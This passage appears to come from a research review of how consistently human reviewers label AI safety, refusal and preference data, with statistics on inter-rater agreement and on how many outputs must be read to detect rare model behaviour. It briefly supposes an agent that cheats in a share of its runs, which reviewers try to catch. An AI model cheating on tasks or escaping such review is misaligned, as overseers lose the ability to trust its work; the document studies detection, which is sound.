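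Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, report agreement between three annotators, all of them language models. Pairwise kappas ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 for whether a response was a refusal, but only from 0.08 to 0.25 for a score from 0 to 4 on how fully a model had understood the user's intent. To give that score, an annotator had to compare the request's action, object, goal, context and format.

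A check against human labels makes it less certain that refusals are easy to label and intent is hard. Two people labelled 400 records, and a third settled their disagreements. Compared with this human consensus, the final automated labels had a kappa of 0.567 for refusals and 0.470 for the intent score, a much smaller gap than the one found when language models were compared with each other. The researchers had deliberately included many borderline records, which could have lowered the figure for refusals. Even so, language models may disagree with each other on judgments where people agree.

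### The rates side by side

The table below includes only agreement between people. The studies used different coefficients and scales, so comparisons are safest between rows from the same study.

| Judgment | Study | Reviewers | Items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference: better of two responses | Dsouza and Kovatchev | 33 students | Response pairs from 720 conversations | 59% |
| Safety: safe or unsafe | Abdelnasser and colleagues | Two experts | 1,440 responses | 85.8%, kappa 0.714 |
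| Safety: under a written policy | Suleymanov and colleagues | Three annotators | Responses from nine attack methods | Kappa 0.786 |
| Action: allow, warn, review or refuse | He and colleagues | Two from a pool of five | 27,819 requests and answers | 85.5%, kappa 0.755 |
| Agent's next step: safe, unsafe or not useful | Tang and colleagues | Two professionals | 158 representative outputs | 86.1%, kappa 0.781 |
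| Agent's next step: safe, unsafe or not useful | Tang and colleagues | The same two | 40 borderline outputs | 85.0%, kappa 0.748 |
| Single feature: refusal or not | Abdelnasser and colleagues | Two experts | 1,440 responses | 90.8%, kappa 0.669 |
| Single feature: is the evidence available? | He and colleagues | Two from a pool of five | 42,375 checks | 91.4%, kappa 0.818 |
| Single feature: is there a risk? | He and colleagues | Two from a pool of five | 42,375 checks | 84.8%, kappa 0.746 |
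| Harm from 1 to 5: GPT-4o | Ford and colleagues | 17 annotators | 726 responses | 79.3%, alpha 0.936 |
| Harm from 1 to 5: GPT-5 | Ford and colleagues | 12 annotators | 726 responses | 61.7%, alpha 0.276 |
| Harm from 1 to 5: Pixtral 12B | Ford and colleagues | 17 annotators | 726 responses | 45.7%, alpha 0.691 |

### How the choice of items and the procedure shift a rate

Changing which items count can raise an agreement rate considerably. He et al. report that their reviewers agreed on 91.0% of cases, with a kappa of 0.817, when deciding between the two intermediate actions, "warn" and "review". This figure covers only the 5,748 items for which both reviewers chose one of those two labels. It leaves out every case in which one reviewer wanted a warning and the other would have allowed or refused the request, so it doesn't show that reviewers handled the subtle cases especially well. On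 the 9,180 items for which at least one reviewer chose "warn" or "review", the two gave the same label only 57% of the time. Both figures are correct, but only the 57% reflects how often a second reviewer would confirm that a case is intermediate and needs a particular kind of care.

Discarding disputed items has a similar effect. In the earlier example, two reviewers agree on 75% of items because everyone gets the easy half right and guesses on the hard half. Suppose a team first collects five labels per item and keeps only the items on which at least four match, as Zhao and colleagues did with their language models. The team keeps all the easy items, but also 37.5% of the hard ones, because at least four of five guesses often match by chance. Two new reviewers would agree on about 86% of the remaining items.

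The filter made the dataset cleaner by cutting the share of hard items from half to 27%. But the labels on the remaining hard items are still guesses, and nothing distinguishes them from the good labels. The higher agreement rate also applies only to the items that were kept. If the discarded kinds of case come up in ordinary use, the benchmark and its agreement rate are little help in predicting how people would judge them.

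When a team measures agreement also matters. Tang et al. and He et al. both calculated it from the first, independent labels, before adjudication, which settles disagreements and gives each item a single final label. In JudiBench, a sixth person and a language model each proposed an answer for every disputed item, and three people who hadn't labelled the item voted between the proposals without knowing who had made them.

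A team could instead report how often its reviewers matched the final labels, which would look much better. Suppose adjudication always sided with one of the two original reviewers, and with each equally often. A JudiBench reviewer would then match the final label on about 93% of items, although two reviewers agreed with each other on only 85.5%. Each reviewer would match the final label in half of the disputes, partly because that label came from the same reviewer.

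He and colleagues sent 4,032 items to adjudication because the two reviewers disagreed, and another 932 because the reviewers agreed but a language model had reached a different answer. This is a sensible precaution against shared mistakes, although it can catch only those the model doesn't also make.

Reducing the number of labels also raises raw agreement. When testing models, He and colleagues sometimes group "allow" with "warn" as decisions to go ahead, and "review" with "refuse" as decisions to hold back. If we group the reviewers' labels this way, agreement rises from 85.5% to 91.8%, although the judgments themselves are unchanged. Kappa rises only from 0.755 to about 0.78, because two reviewers labelling at random would also match more often with two labels than with four.

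Merging labels can make a bigger difference when most disputes are between neighbouring scores. Wang and colleagues also reduced their five-level intent score to pass or fail. In the human check, this raised agreement between the automated labels and the human consensus from 59.3% to 87.1%, and kappa from 0.470 to 0.743. People could apparently tell whether a model had broadly understood a request much better than they could score its understanding exactly. The low agreement on the full scale matters much less if a team needs only a pass or fail.

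A very high agreement figure can depend on a few items. Across 32,000 records in Wang and colleagues' study, the three language models had a perfect kappa of 1.0 on whether a response wrongly refused a harmless request. But the final labels contain only one such refusal, so the score appears to depend on that one item. If one annotator had missed it, that annotator's kappa with each of the others would have been 0, while raw agreement would still have been above 99.99%.

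The effect of reviewers' expertise is much harder to judge. The highest rates in the table come from experts or small groups of annotators, while the students matched on only 59%. But the students were choosing between responses, often without a rule for deciding, while the experts were applying written definitions. To measure the effect of expertise, researchers would have to give both groups the same items and instructions. "Expert" also covers very different qualifications. Tang and colleagues' reviewers, for example, knew mobile apps well from their work, which is useful for recognising a risky tap but doesn't make them specialists in AI safety.

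### Which judgments people repeat

The most informative comparisons come from reviewers who made several judgments about the same material. JudiBench's reviewers answered yes, no or uncertain when asked whether the evidence needed for a decision was available and, separately, whether there was a risk. They disagreed about the evidence in 3,643 of 42,375 checks and about the risk in 6,441, or nearly 80% more often. Kappa was 0.818 for evidence and 0.746 for risk.

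This fits the idea that people agree more readily on what they can see than on what it means. One of JudiBench's examples is a photo of a frayed lifting sling. Two people can both see the damage and still disagree about whether a request involving the sling is risky, since that depends on what the user plans to do with it. The annotators who compared pairs of AI responses in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* similarly agreed more about form than about meaning.

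The evidence on refusals is less clear, since SalamahBench's experts had higher raw agreement on refusals than on safety but lower kappa. People seem to judge fairly consistently when the judgment concerns something visible, or when written rules connect what they see to a small number of labels. They are less consistent about exactly how harmful something is, whether acceptable help needs a warning, and which of two responses is better.

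Even a high, carefully measured agreement rate may hold only for the reviewers who produced it. JudiBench's 85.5% has a sampling error of less than half a percentage point because it covers 27,819 items, but only five people supplied the labels. Those five would probably agree at nearly the same rate on new items, but different reviewers might not, especially if the original five had developed shared habits for unclear cases.

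A high agreement rate also doesn't show that reviewers followed the right rule. Tang and colleagues scored the same outputs under two protocols, one strict and one minimal, for what an agent may do without asking the user again. Across 200 moments, the actions of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro counted as safe 62.5% of the time under the strict protocol and 36.0% under the minimal one. The share counted as unsafe rose from 7.5% to 34.0%. Two reviewers could agree perfectly under either protocol, but their conclusion about the agent's safety would be very different depending on which one they used.

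## Experiments on why reviewers disagree with each other and with themselves

Repeat ratings by the same person help separate random slips from different standards, but few datasets contain them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two existing datasets for people who happened to rate the same or nearly the same thing more than once. They argue that many of the ratings used to train language models may not reflect a real preference.

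### One person rating twice

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the person rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software saved the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show the person the number. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, because they wanted people's own opinions. They acknowledge that a slider adds some noise to each person's ratings.

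Ghafouri and colleagues report 683 pairs of very similar exchanges in which the same person rated both. In 136 of the pairs (20%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart. Some differences were much larger. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Another gave 89 and 15 to the same correct explanation of whether you can bury a geocache, a box that hobbyists hide for others to find.

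But the 20% isn't a clean measure of how often people contradict themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had the same user message, but only 65 also had the same answer, and in 44 of those the answers came from the same model. So in more than half of the supposed contradictions, the person was scoring two different answers, and one may well have been better. Ghafouri and colleagues applied these filters only to the inconsistent pairs, so the 44 cases can't be turned into a rate.

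A much higher figure in the same paper, that the typical PRISM participant scored 56% of similar pairs inconsistently, is probably misleading. An appendix reports 55% inconsistency among 43,933 pairs, although the same similarity threshold had produced only 683. The larger count may include different answers to the same message. Four answers to one message make six pairs, so PRISM's opening messages alone could supply about 48,000. If so, most of these "inconsistent" scores come from people rating some answers higher than others, as Kirk and colleagues had asked them to do.

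Even the 44 identical cases may not all come from separate occasions. After the opening message, PRISM participants rated two answers at a time, both from the same model. If the model produced the same short reply twice, the participant would have seen the copies side by side and might have scored them differently just to pick one. Several of the examples come from the middle of a conversation, where this could have happened.

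The other dataset is PluriHarms. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. The items were requests to an AI system rather than its responses, and Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline ones. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs and judged three of them to be equivalent requests in different words:

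| Request | Average, first wording | Average, second wording | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

Across the three pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. Many people changed their rating of the app request considerably, but about as much in one direction as the other, so the average hardly moved. With the reactor, people rated the first wording 15 points higher on average, and another hundred people would probably show the same gap.

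It is less certain that the reactor gap is a mistake, because a reasonable person could find the first wording, which contains "ignoring alarms", more worrying than the second, which is about maximising power output. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and three pairs are too few to show how much wording matters in general. A follow-up survey by Ghafouri and colleagues had only 15 participants.

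The researchers also report that 240 of 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms (36%) were at least 15 points apart, but that total includes the four pairs of prompts that they considered unequal in harm. In about 106 of the 240, the person sensibly gave the higher rating to the prompt that the researchers thought worse. The 31 cases in which someone rated the worse prompt more than 15 points lower are more worrying. One person gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

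### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers know that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that the same people's answers on several political issues were only weakly correlated from one interview to the next.

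A constructed preference is a view that someone forms while answering a question, based on whatever the question brings to mind. In a well-known 1971 study, people chose one option over another but gave a higher number to the option they had rejected. Something similar may explain the mismatch between the scores and the direct choices of Dsouza and Kovatchev's students. In PRISM, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Each score may depend on whether the answer first seemed balanced or evasive.

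The distinction matters for training. A constructed preference still carries some information about what the person cares about, whereas a non-attitude carries none.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 identical PRISM cases into 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 task errors and 1 real but unsettled view. In one of the task errors, a participant gave 47 to an answer that merely repeated the question. The 57% share of non-attitudes doesn't apply to ratings in general, because the sample includes only cases whose scores were at least 15 points apart. It leaves out anyone who gave a greeting 80 both times, for example. The categories also depend partly on the subject matter. Ghafouri and colleagues assumed that nobody could have a stable preference about a routine greeting, and they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes.

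A simpler explanation for the inconsistencies may be that people weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues argue against this because the inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks and rate clear items consistently, and because they vary with content and wording. Their argument is more convincing for the reactor prompts than for the greetings. A person with dozens of answers to rate has little reason to place the slider carefully for "Hello", and a careless rating there would look the same as a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that they can't observe what people were thinking.

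Ghafouri and colleagues argue that reviewers' errors lean in one direction, so they don't cancel out over thousands of ratings as random errors would. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the reviewers gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. They also report that removing the inconsistent reviewers changed the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts.

But their measure of inconsistency here compares the spread of a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, with the spread in random groups of that person's ratings, rather than using repeat ratings. Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harm. Someone who gives 95 to a request for self-harm methods and 20 to a question about prevention would look less consistent than someone who gives every self-harm prompt 95, and would also have a lower average. So inconsistent reviewers could appear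 lenient partly because some of them judge more finely.

The headline figure of 18.6% is also doubtful. In the detailed analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five reviewers and took their majority label. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be where the 18.6% comes from.

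Still, averaging wouldn't remove a shared reaction to wording, such as the one the reactor prompts suggest. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that some statistical models could allow for this, but someone would first have to collect data that reveals it.

Planned repeats would be much better evidence than accidental ones and needn't cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each reviewer 5–8% of their items again, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, a project that pays $5,000 for 10,000 labels would spend another $250 on 500 repeats. These repeats are enough to identify reviewers who answer almost at random, but a team would also have to vary the wording to tell non-attitudes from constructed preferences.

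### Stable differences between people

Repeat ratings can't identify reviewers who consistently interpret a question differently. If one reviewer takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can be perfectly consistent and still disagree with the other.

To study differences between people, researchers need many ratings of the same items. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States assess the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Reviewers judged the chatbot's last response by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. A "yes" to any question marked the response as unsafe. The researchers removed 19 people who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings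 per conversation.

Safety experts had labelled the same conversations, and the crowd's majority disagreed with them on 34%. For 30% of all the conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", and for the other 4% the reverse was true.

Random mistakes can't explain a gap this large. If each of the 104 people had shared the experts' standard but made independent mistakes on 40% of conversations, their majority vote would still have matched the experts on about 98% of conversations. The actual figure was 66%, so most reviewers must often have applied a more lenient standard or missed something the experts noticed, though we can't tell which from the labels alone.

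Aroyo and colleagues recruited people of different ages, genders and ethnic groups and found that background affects these judgments, though some characteristics matter more than others. Which group agrees most can also depend on how agreement is measured. Latine reviewers agreed with each other most by a chance-corrected coefficient, but White reviewers did by the share who chose the most popular answer. Each ethnic group had 13 to 25 members, so a few unusual individuals could noticeably affect its results. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from error and poor task design.

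In PluriHarms, reviewers' backgrounds explained little of the variation in their harm ratings. Reviewers who had experienced more online abuse or used social media more gave higher ratings, and those who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. Together with psychological traits such as values and empathy, these characteristics accounted for about 2% of the variance, or 7% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact. The features of the prompts accounted for 27%. Li and colleagues consider the small effect of personal traits meaningful because most of the variation comes from the prompts. But knowing a reviewer's age, education and politics would help little in predicting an individual rating.

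A reviewer's labels may be a better guide to their standards than their background. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, used DICES to work out the rules that individual reviewers seemed to follow. They listed features a conversation might have, such as a false claim by the user or a follow-up question from the chatbot, and had a language model mark which were present. They then searched for short combinations of features that predicted when each reviewer would say "unsafe", and compared these rules with ones that predicted the experts' labels.

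Some reviewers misunderstood the task, which was to judge the chatbot, and called a conversation unsafe because the user had behaved badly, although the chatbot had responded safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. In one conversation, when a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, the chatbot talked warmly about the wonders of nature and asked about Mount Everest. A third group objected to friendly follow-up questions about harmful topics.

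Clearer instructions or training should help reviewers who judge the wrong speaker, but Oesterling and colleagues blame disagreements over changes of subject and follow-up questions on the safety policy, which doesn't clearly say whether they are acceptable. They also found differences between groups. For example, millennials were more likely than older reviewers to consider the flat-Earth answer unsafe. They call such differences value pluralism and suggest that developers discuss how to accommodate them. But they admit that value pluralism is hard to separate from ambiguity, because anyone who clarifies an ambiguous policy has to decide whose values it should follow.

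Oesterling and colleagues tested their method on two language models, one instructed to treat weapons as safe and the other to treat drugs as safe. The method correctly identified the difference from the labels alone, which is some evidence that it can recover real rules. Human reviewers' rules are harder to recover because each reviewer supplied only 350 labels, and several rules might fit those equally well.

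The method also looks only for reasons why a reviewer called something unsafe when the experts did not. Among the majority labels, it was over seven times as common for the experts to call something unsafe when the majority did not, and misreadings such as blaming the chatbot for the user's behaviour can't explain those cases.

### Why people prefer different responses

Reviewers giving preference labels can disagree even when both responses are good. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets of paired responses, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They left out pairs on which reviewers had only slight preferences or none, and found opposing preferences in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's.

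They then examined samples of these pairs and listed the likely reasons for each disagreement. The most common was length, which they cited in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, for example, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. They cited formatting in 20% and 32% of cases, respectively, and ambiguous requests in 20% and 22%. In one ambiguous request, a user told the model to pretend to be a database server. In one response, the model described itself as a robust, scalable server. In the other, it displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

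Errors in the responses contributed to only 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. A case could have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than reviewers' mistakes.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers inferred the causes themselves, and when three of them independently coded the same examples, their kappas were only 0.59 and 0.58. More importantly, a difference in length between two answers doesn't show that the reviewers had stable preferences about length. Someone without a settled view could prefer the long answer today and the short one tomorrow, and the researchers would still attribute the disagreement to length.

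Reviewers with the same tastes can still disagree often if they make random mistakes. Each MultiPref pair had four reviewers. If all four had the same preferences but each made a random mistake on 10% of pairs, at least one would disagree with the others on about 34% of pairs. The stronger evidence for different tastes comes from the 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs on which reviewers had significant preferences in opposite directions. These conflicts are less likely to come from reviewers wavering between two similar answers, though they would be more convincing if the reviewers had judged the same pairs again and kept their preferences.

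These disagreements affect training. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models predicted about as strong a preference when people were divided as when they agreed. This happened even when the models were trained on every individual label instead of the majority's choice. A language model that learns from such a reward model could be pushed firmly towards long answers even if reviewers were divided over them.

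### Mistakes that reviewers share

People can also agree because they make the same mistake. In an early experiment on this, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed older language models to answer either very confidently or with caution and uncertainty. Crowdworkers who didn't know about these instructions then marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

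The crowdworkers missed some of the factual errors that the researchers found, and they missed more in the confident answers. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. More confident answers also received higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that confidence caused the higher ratings, since better answers may also sound more confident.

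The researchers used their own labels as the standard, and they knew what they were looking for. Even so, the experiment gives good reason to think that a confident tone makes people less likely to notice errors. Adding reviewers wouldn't solve this, since most of them would share the bias.

Attention checks wouldn't solve it either. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed reviewers an answer to a completely different question, and the reviewers correctly rated it lower more than 97% of the time. But they also tended to report more factual errors in these misplaced answers, which should have been about as accurate as the others. They apparently assumed that an answer that was bad in one way was bad in other ways too. This also weakens Ghafouri and colleagues' reply about inattention, because a person can pass an obvious check and still not read every answer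 carefully.

More recent evidence suggests that features other than tone also skew ratings. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators gave higher ratings to chatbot answers with more depth and references, even when the quality was questionable. The density of information hid contradictions and factual errors. Evaluators who gave the same score sometimes explained it differently. This is a weaker test than Hosking and colleagues' because it didn't deliberately vary depth to isolate its effect, but it concerns features common in current models' long, well-referenced answers.

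### Error or information

The argument for treating disagreement as error starts from what the labels are for. A developer who has decided what counts as unsafe needs to know whether a response meets that definition, so a reviewer who judges the user's message instead has made a mistake. Keeping that label as a minority view would teach the model the same mistake. Likewise, one person's scores of 10 and 100 for the same greeting can't both describe that person's preference. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback, describes methods based on this view, which treat people's choices as noisy and estimate how reliable each person is so that developers can give more weight to reliable people's choices.

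The case against majority voting is that it often decides a question nobody has examined. The reviewers who objected when the chatbot changed the subject had noticed a gap in the safety policy. If the vote discards their labels, the developer never learns about the gap. People may also face different risks from the same response, so a majority can outvote those with the most to lose. And when someone asks what people prefer, their disagreement is part of the answer.

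The two sides often have different disagreements in mind. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates causes in the data, the task and the reviewer, and distinguishes systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation, which it could not. An older classification cited in *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) includes changes in a reviewer's state of mind over time. To find out which cause is at work, a team could ask people to repeat some labels, and could then clarify the instructions:

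| Cause of disagreement | On a repeat rating | With clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Careless slip | The label often changes | Little improvement |
| No settled view | The label often changes, especially if the wording does | Labels may settle, but on the view in the instructions |
| Different reading of the task | The label usually stays the same | Agreement should rise |
| Different values | The label usually stays the same | People may follow the rule but still think it wrong |

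Another test is whether a person's earlier ratings predict their later ones. Li and colleagues found that AI safety models predicted harm ratings significantly better when adapted to the individual reviewer, which is hard to explain if reviewers disagree only because of random slips. Some of the improvement could come from reviewers who give high ratings to everything, but that is also a stable habit.

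Finding that people disagree more on some items than others is weaker evidence that their values cause the disagreement. Li and colleagues found the most disagreement about prompts of medium to high harm, where people's values might be expected to divide them. But people without a settled view would also waver most on borderline items, and ratings near the ends of a scale have less room to vary.

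There is good evidence that some disagreement is systematic. DICES is the clearest example, because slips can't explain why the crowd differed from the experts. There is much less evidence that most disagreement is systematic, or that most of it is noise. The proportion probably varies by task, so it makes sense to keep every reviewer's label even when a project will train on the majority vote, because a team can't recover the individual labels from the majority later.

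### Rubrics, training and discussion

*Bridging the Gap* recommends reducing bias by giving reviewers clear guidelines and asking them to give reasons. Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, several examples and trained reviewers would partly correct the tendency to find extra errors in a bad answer, but they didn't test this. In *Plausibility as Failure*, evaluators using a simpler and more analytical scoring scheme still interpreted nuances differently and had different thresholds for what was good enough.

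Clearer instructions can raise agreement with or without making the labels more valid, depending on what the instructions change. If DICES reviewers had been prominently reminded to judge only the chatbot's last response, some would have stopped judging the user, and their labels would have come closer to what Aroyo and colleagues wanted to measure. A rule that every change of subject counts as safe could raise agreement just as much, but the labels would then reflect the rule writer's decision, and reviewers who had spotted a real problem would no longer report it.

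Better training can lower agreement. Suppose 20 of 100 confident answers contain a false claim, and two reviewers approve all 100. They agree perfectly, and each is right 80% of the time. If one learns to check claims and catches 15 of the 20, that reviewer's accuracy rises to 95%, but their agreement falls to 85%. If both learn to check and each independently catches 15, they agree on 92.5% of answers on average. Both reviewers are now much more accurate than at the start, but a team that measured only agreement would conclude that the training had failed.

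Discussion can similarly help or harm. It improves a label when one reviewer points out a sentence that the other missed, but if the less confident reviewer simply gives in, the two labels will match and contain less information than before. Collecting independent labels first, as He and colleagues did for JudiBench, at least preserves a record of the original disagreement.

To test a rubric properly, researchers would give it to one group of reviewers and withhold it from another. Both groups would label already fact-checked answers, then relabel some of them later. For judgments without a checkable answer, such as whether changing the subject is safe, the researchers could ask reviewers afterwards whether they agreed with the rule they had applied.

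## The arithmetic of how much must be read to find a pattern

Even reviewers who never made a mistake could miss a behaviour because it didn't occur in any of the outputs they read. If the outputs are a random sample, this risk depends only on how common the behaviour is and how many outputs the reviewers read.

### Seeing a behaviour at least once

Suppose a behaviour occurs in a share p of a model's outputs. A randomly chosen output then has a chance of 1 − p of not showing it, and the chance that none of n outputs shows it is (1 − p)ⁿ. So a reviewer who reads n outputs sees the behaviour at least once with probability

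1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent cheats in 1% of its runs, someone who reads 100 runs has a 63% chance of finding at least one case. For a 95% chance, that person has to read about 300.

A team can also run the formula in reverse after reading n outputs and finding nothing. A clean sample doesn't show that the behaviour never occurs, but it does make high rates implausible. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, the team sets the chance of a clean sample to 5%:

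(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean outputs, the behaviour could still occur in up to 1% of outputs, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the limit rises to about 1.5%.

Medical researchers use the rule to estimate how common an unobserved side effect could be. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, calculated in advance that if none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

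The result is an upper limit and can be far above the true rate. If a model never cheats, a team that reads 300 outputs still gets a limit of 1%, and a team that reads 30,000 gets a limit of 0.01%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, reports that regulators want companies to use the rule when they assign a frequency to a side effect that trials never detected, which can make the side effect look more common than it is.

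### Reading time and traffic

The number of outputs needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the behaviour, and so does the time needed to read them. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. At that speed, and with outputs of 500 words each, the reading would take:

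| How often the behaviour occurs | Outputs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 105 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 1,050 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 105,000 hours |

The 1,050 hours of reading needed for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 outputs would take about six months of full-time work. Even a quick reader, at 300 words a minute, would need more than 800 hours. Both figures exclude time spent checking citations or thinking about doubtful cases, and assume the reader's attention never slips.

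Agent transcripts can be much longer than 500 words. If each were 20,000 words long, reading 300 of them would take 420 hours. A team that found no cheating in them could still conclude only that the rate was probably below 1%.

By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The figure is probably higher now. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users then, and in 2026 OpenAI reported more than 1 billion active users across all its products, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. If ChatGPT writes one response to each message, the six months of reading would cover about one second of its output, even at the mid-2025 rate. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 responses would occur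 250,000 times a day.

About 11 million people would each have to read for eight hours to get through one day's responses, assuming 500 words per response. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used an automated pipeline to classify a representative sample of conversations.

The number of outputs reviewers must read depends on how rare a behaviour is, not on how many users the model has. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of outputs, reading 300 at random gives a 95% chance of seeing it, whether the model has written a million responses or a trillion. Heavy traffic matters because it lowers the rate that a developer can tolerate. Suppose a model writes 2.5 billion responses a day, and its developer wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 100 of them are dangerous in a certain way. That is one response in 25 million, so reviewers would have to read 75 million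 responses and find no such case. This would take 2.6 million hours, or about 1,300 people working for a year.

### Labelling errors when cases are rare

These figures all assume that a reviewer recognises every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for combining medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse effects, as well as how many patients they studied, when a study reports none.

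If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of outputs, a reviewer who catches 80% of true cases will flag it in only 0.8p of them. After n outputs without a flag, the rule of three then puts the upper limit on p at 3/(0.8n), or 3.75/n. For 300 outputs, that limit is 1.25% instead of 1%. To have a 95% chance of catching a one-in-10,000 behaviour, the reviewer must read about 37,500 outputs instead of 30,000.

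That is a fairly small penalty, but it applies only if the misses are random. If reviewers never recognise one form of cheating, perhaps because their instructions don't mention it, they will catch none of it however much they read.

False alarms cause much more trouble. Suppose the same reviewer also wrongly flags 1% of the outputs that don't show the behaviour. Among 30,000 outputs with about 3 true cases, the reviewer flags two or three of those cases and about 300 of the other outputs, so fewer than 1% of the flags are real. Yet this reviewer judges 99% of outputs correctly. Two such reviewers who made their mistakes independently would have 98% raw agreement but a kappa close to zero.

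A second reviewer can remove many of the false flags by rereading the 300 or so flagged outputs, which takes less than 11 hours. If the second reviewer has the same error rates and makes mistakes independently, about five flags will remain, and two of them will be real. In practice, more false flags would probably remain, because an output that misled one person is likely to mislead another. The second reviewer also can't recover cases that the first one missed.

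It is much harder to estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs from the number of flags. With these error rates, the flagged share of outputs is 0.8p + 0.01(1 − p), which can be solved for p:

p = (flagged share − 0.01) / (0.8 − 0.01)

Here the flagged share is about 1.008%, and the formula correctly gives 0.01%. But the team has to know the false-alarm rate almost exactly. If it used 0.9% instead of 1%, it would estimate 41 true cases among the 30,000 outputs instead of 3, and if it used 1.1%, it would get a negative number.

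Reading more outputs doesn't solve this. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the flagged share, but nearly all the flags are mistakes, and the team still has to subtract them. If the false-alarm rate is uncertain by just a tenth of a percentage point, reviewers can't distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 outputs from one that never occurs, even if they read a billion outputs. The team would first have to reduce the false alarms, for example by investigating each flag until it was confident in the result.

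### Comparing two models

A developer often wants to know whether a new model misbehaves more than the old one, which a single case can't show. Similarly, the methoxyflurane study's planners expected a few liver problems among their patients, so they included a comparison group of about the same size.

The necessary sample depends on two kinds of risk. A significance level of 5% means that if the models are really the same, the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. Power of 80% means that if the models do differ by the amount in question, the test will detect it 80% of the time. For two models with rates p₁ and p₂, the number of outputs needed from each is about

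n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The part in square brackets measures how much the counts vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample.

To distinguish a rate of 2% from a rate of 3%, a team needs about 3,800 outputs from each model if the labels are perfect. If reviewers catch 80% of true cases and wrongly flag 1% of the rest, they will flag 2.58% of one model's outputs and 3.37% of the other's. These errors shrink the difference and increase the chance variation, so the team needs about 7,250 outputs per model. Reading both sets would take over 500 hours.

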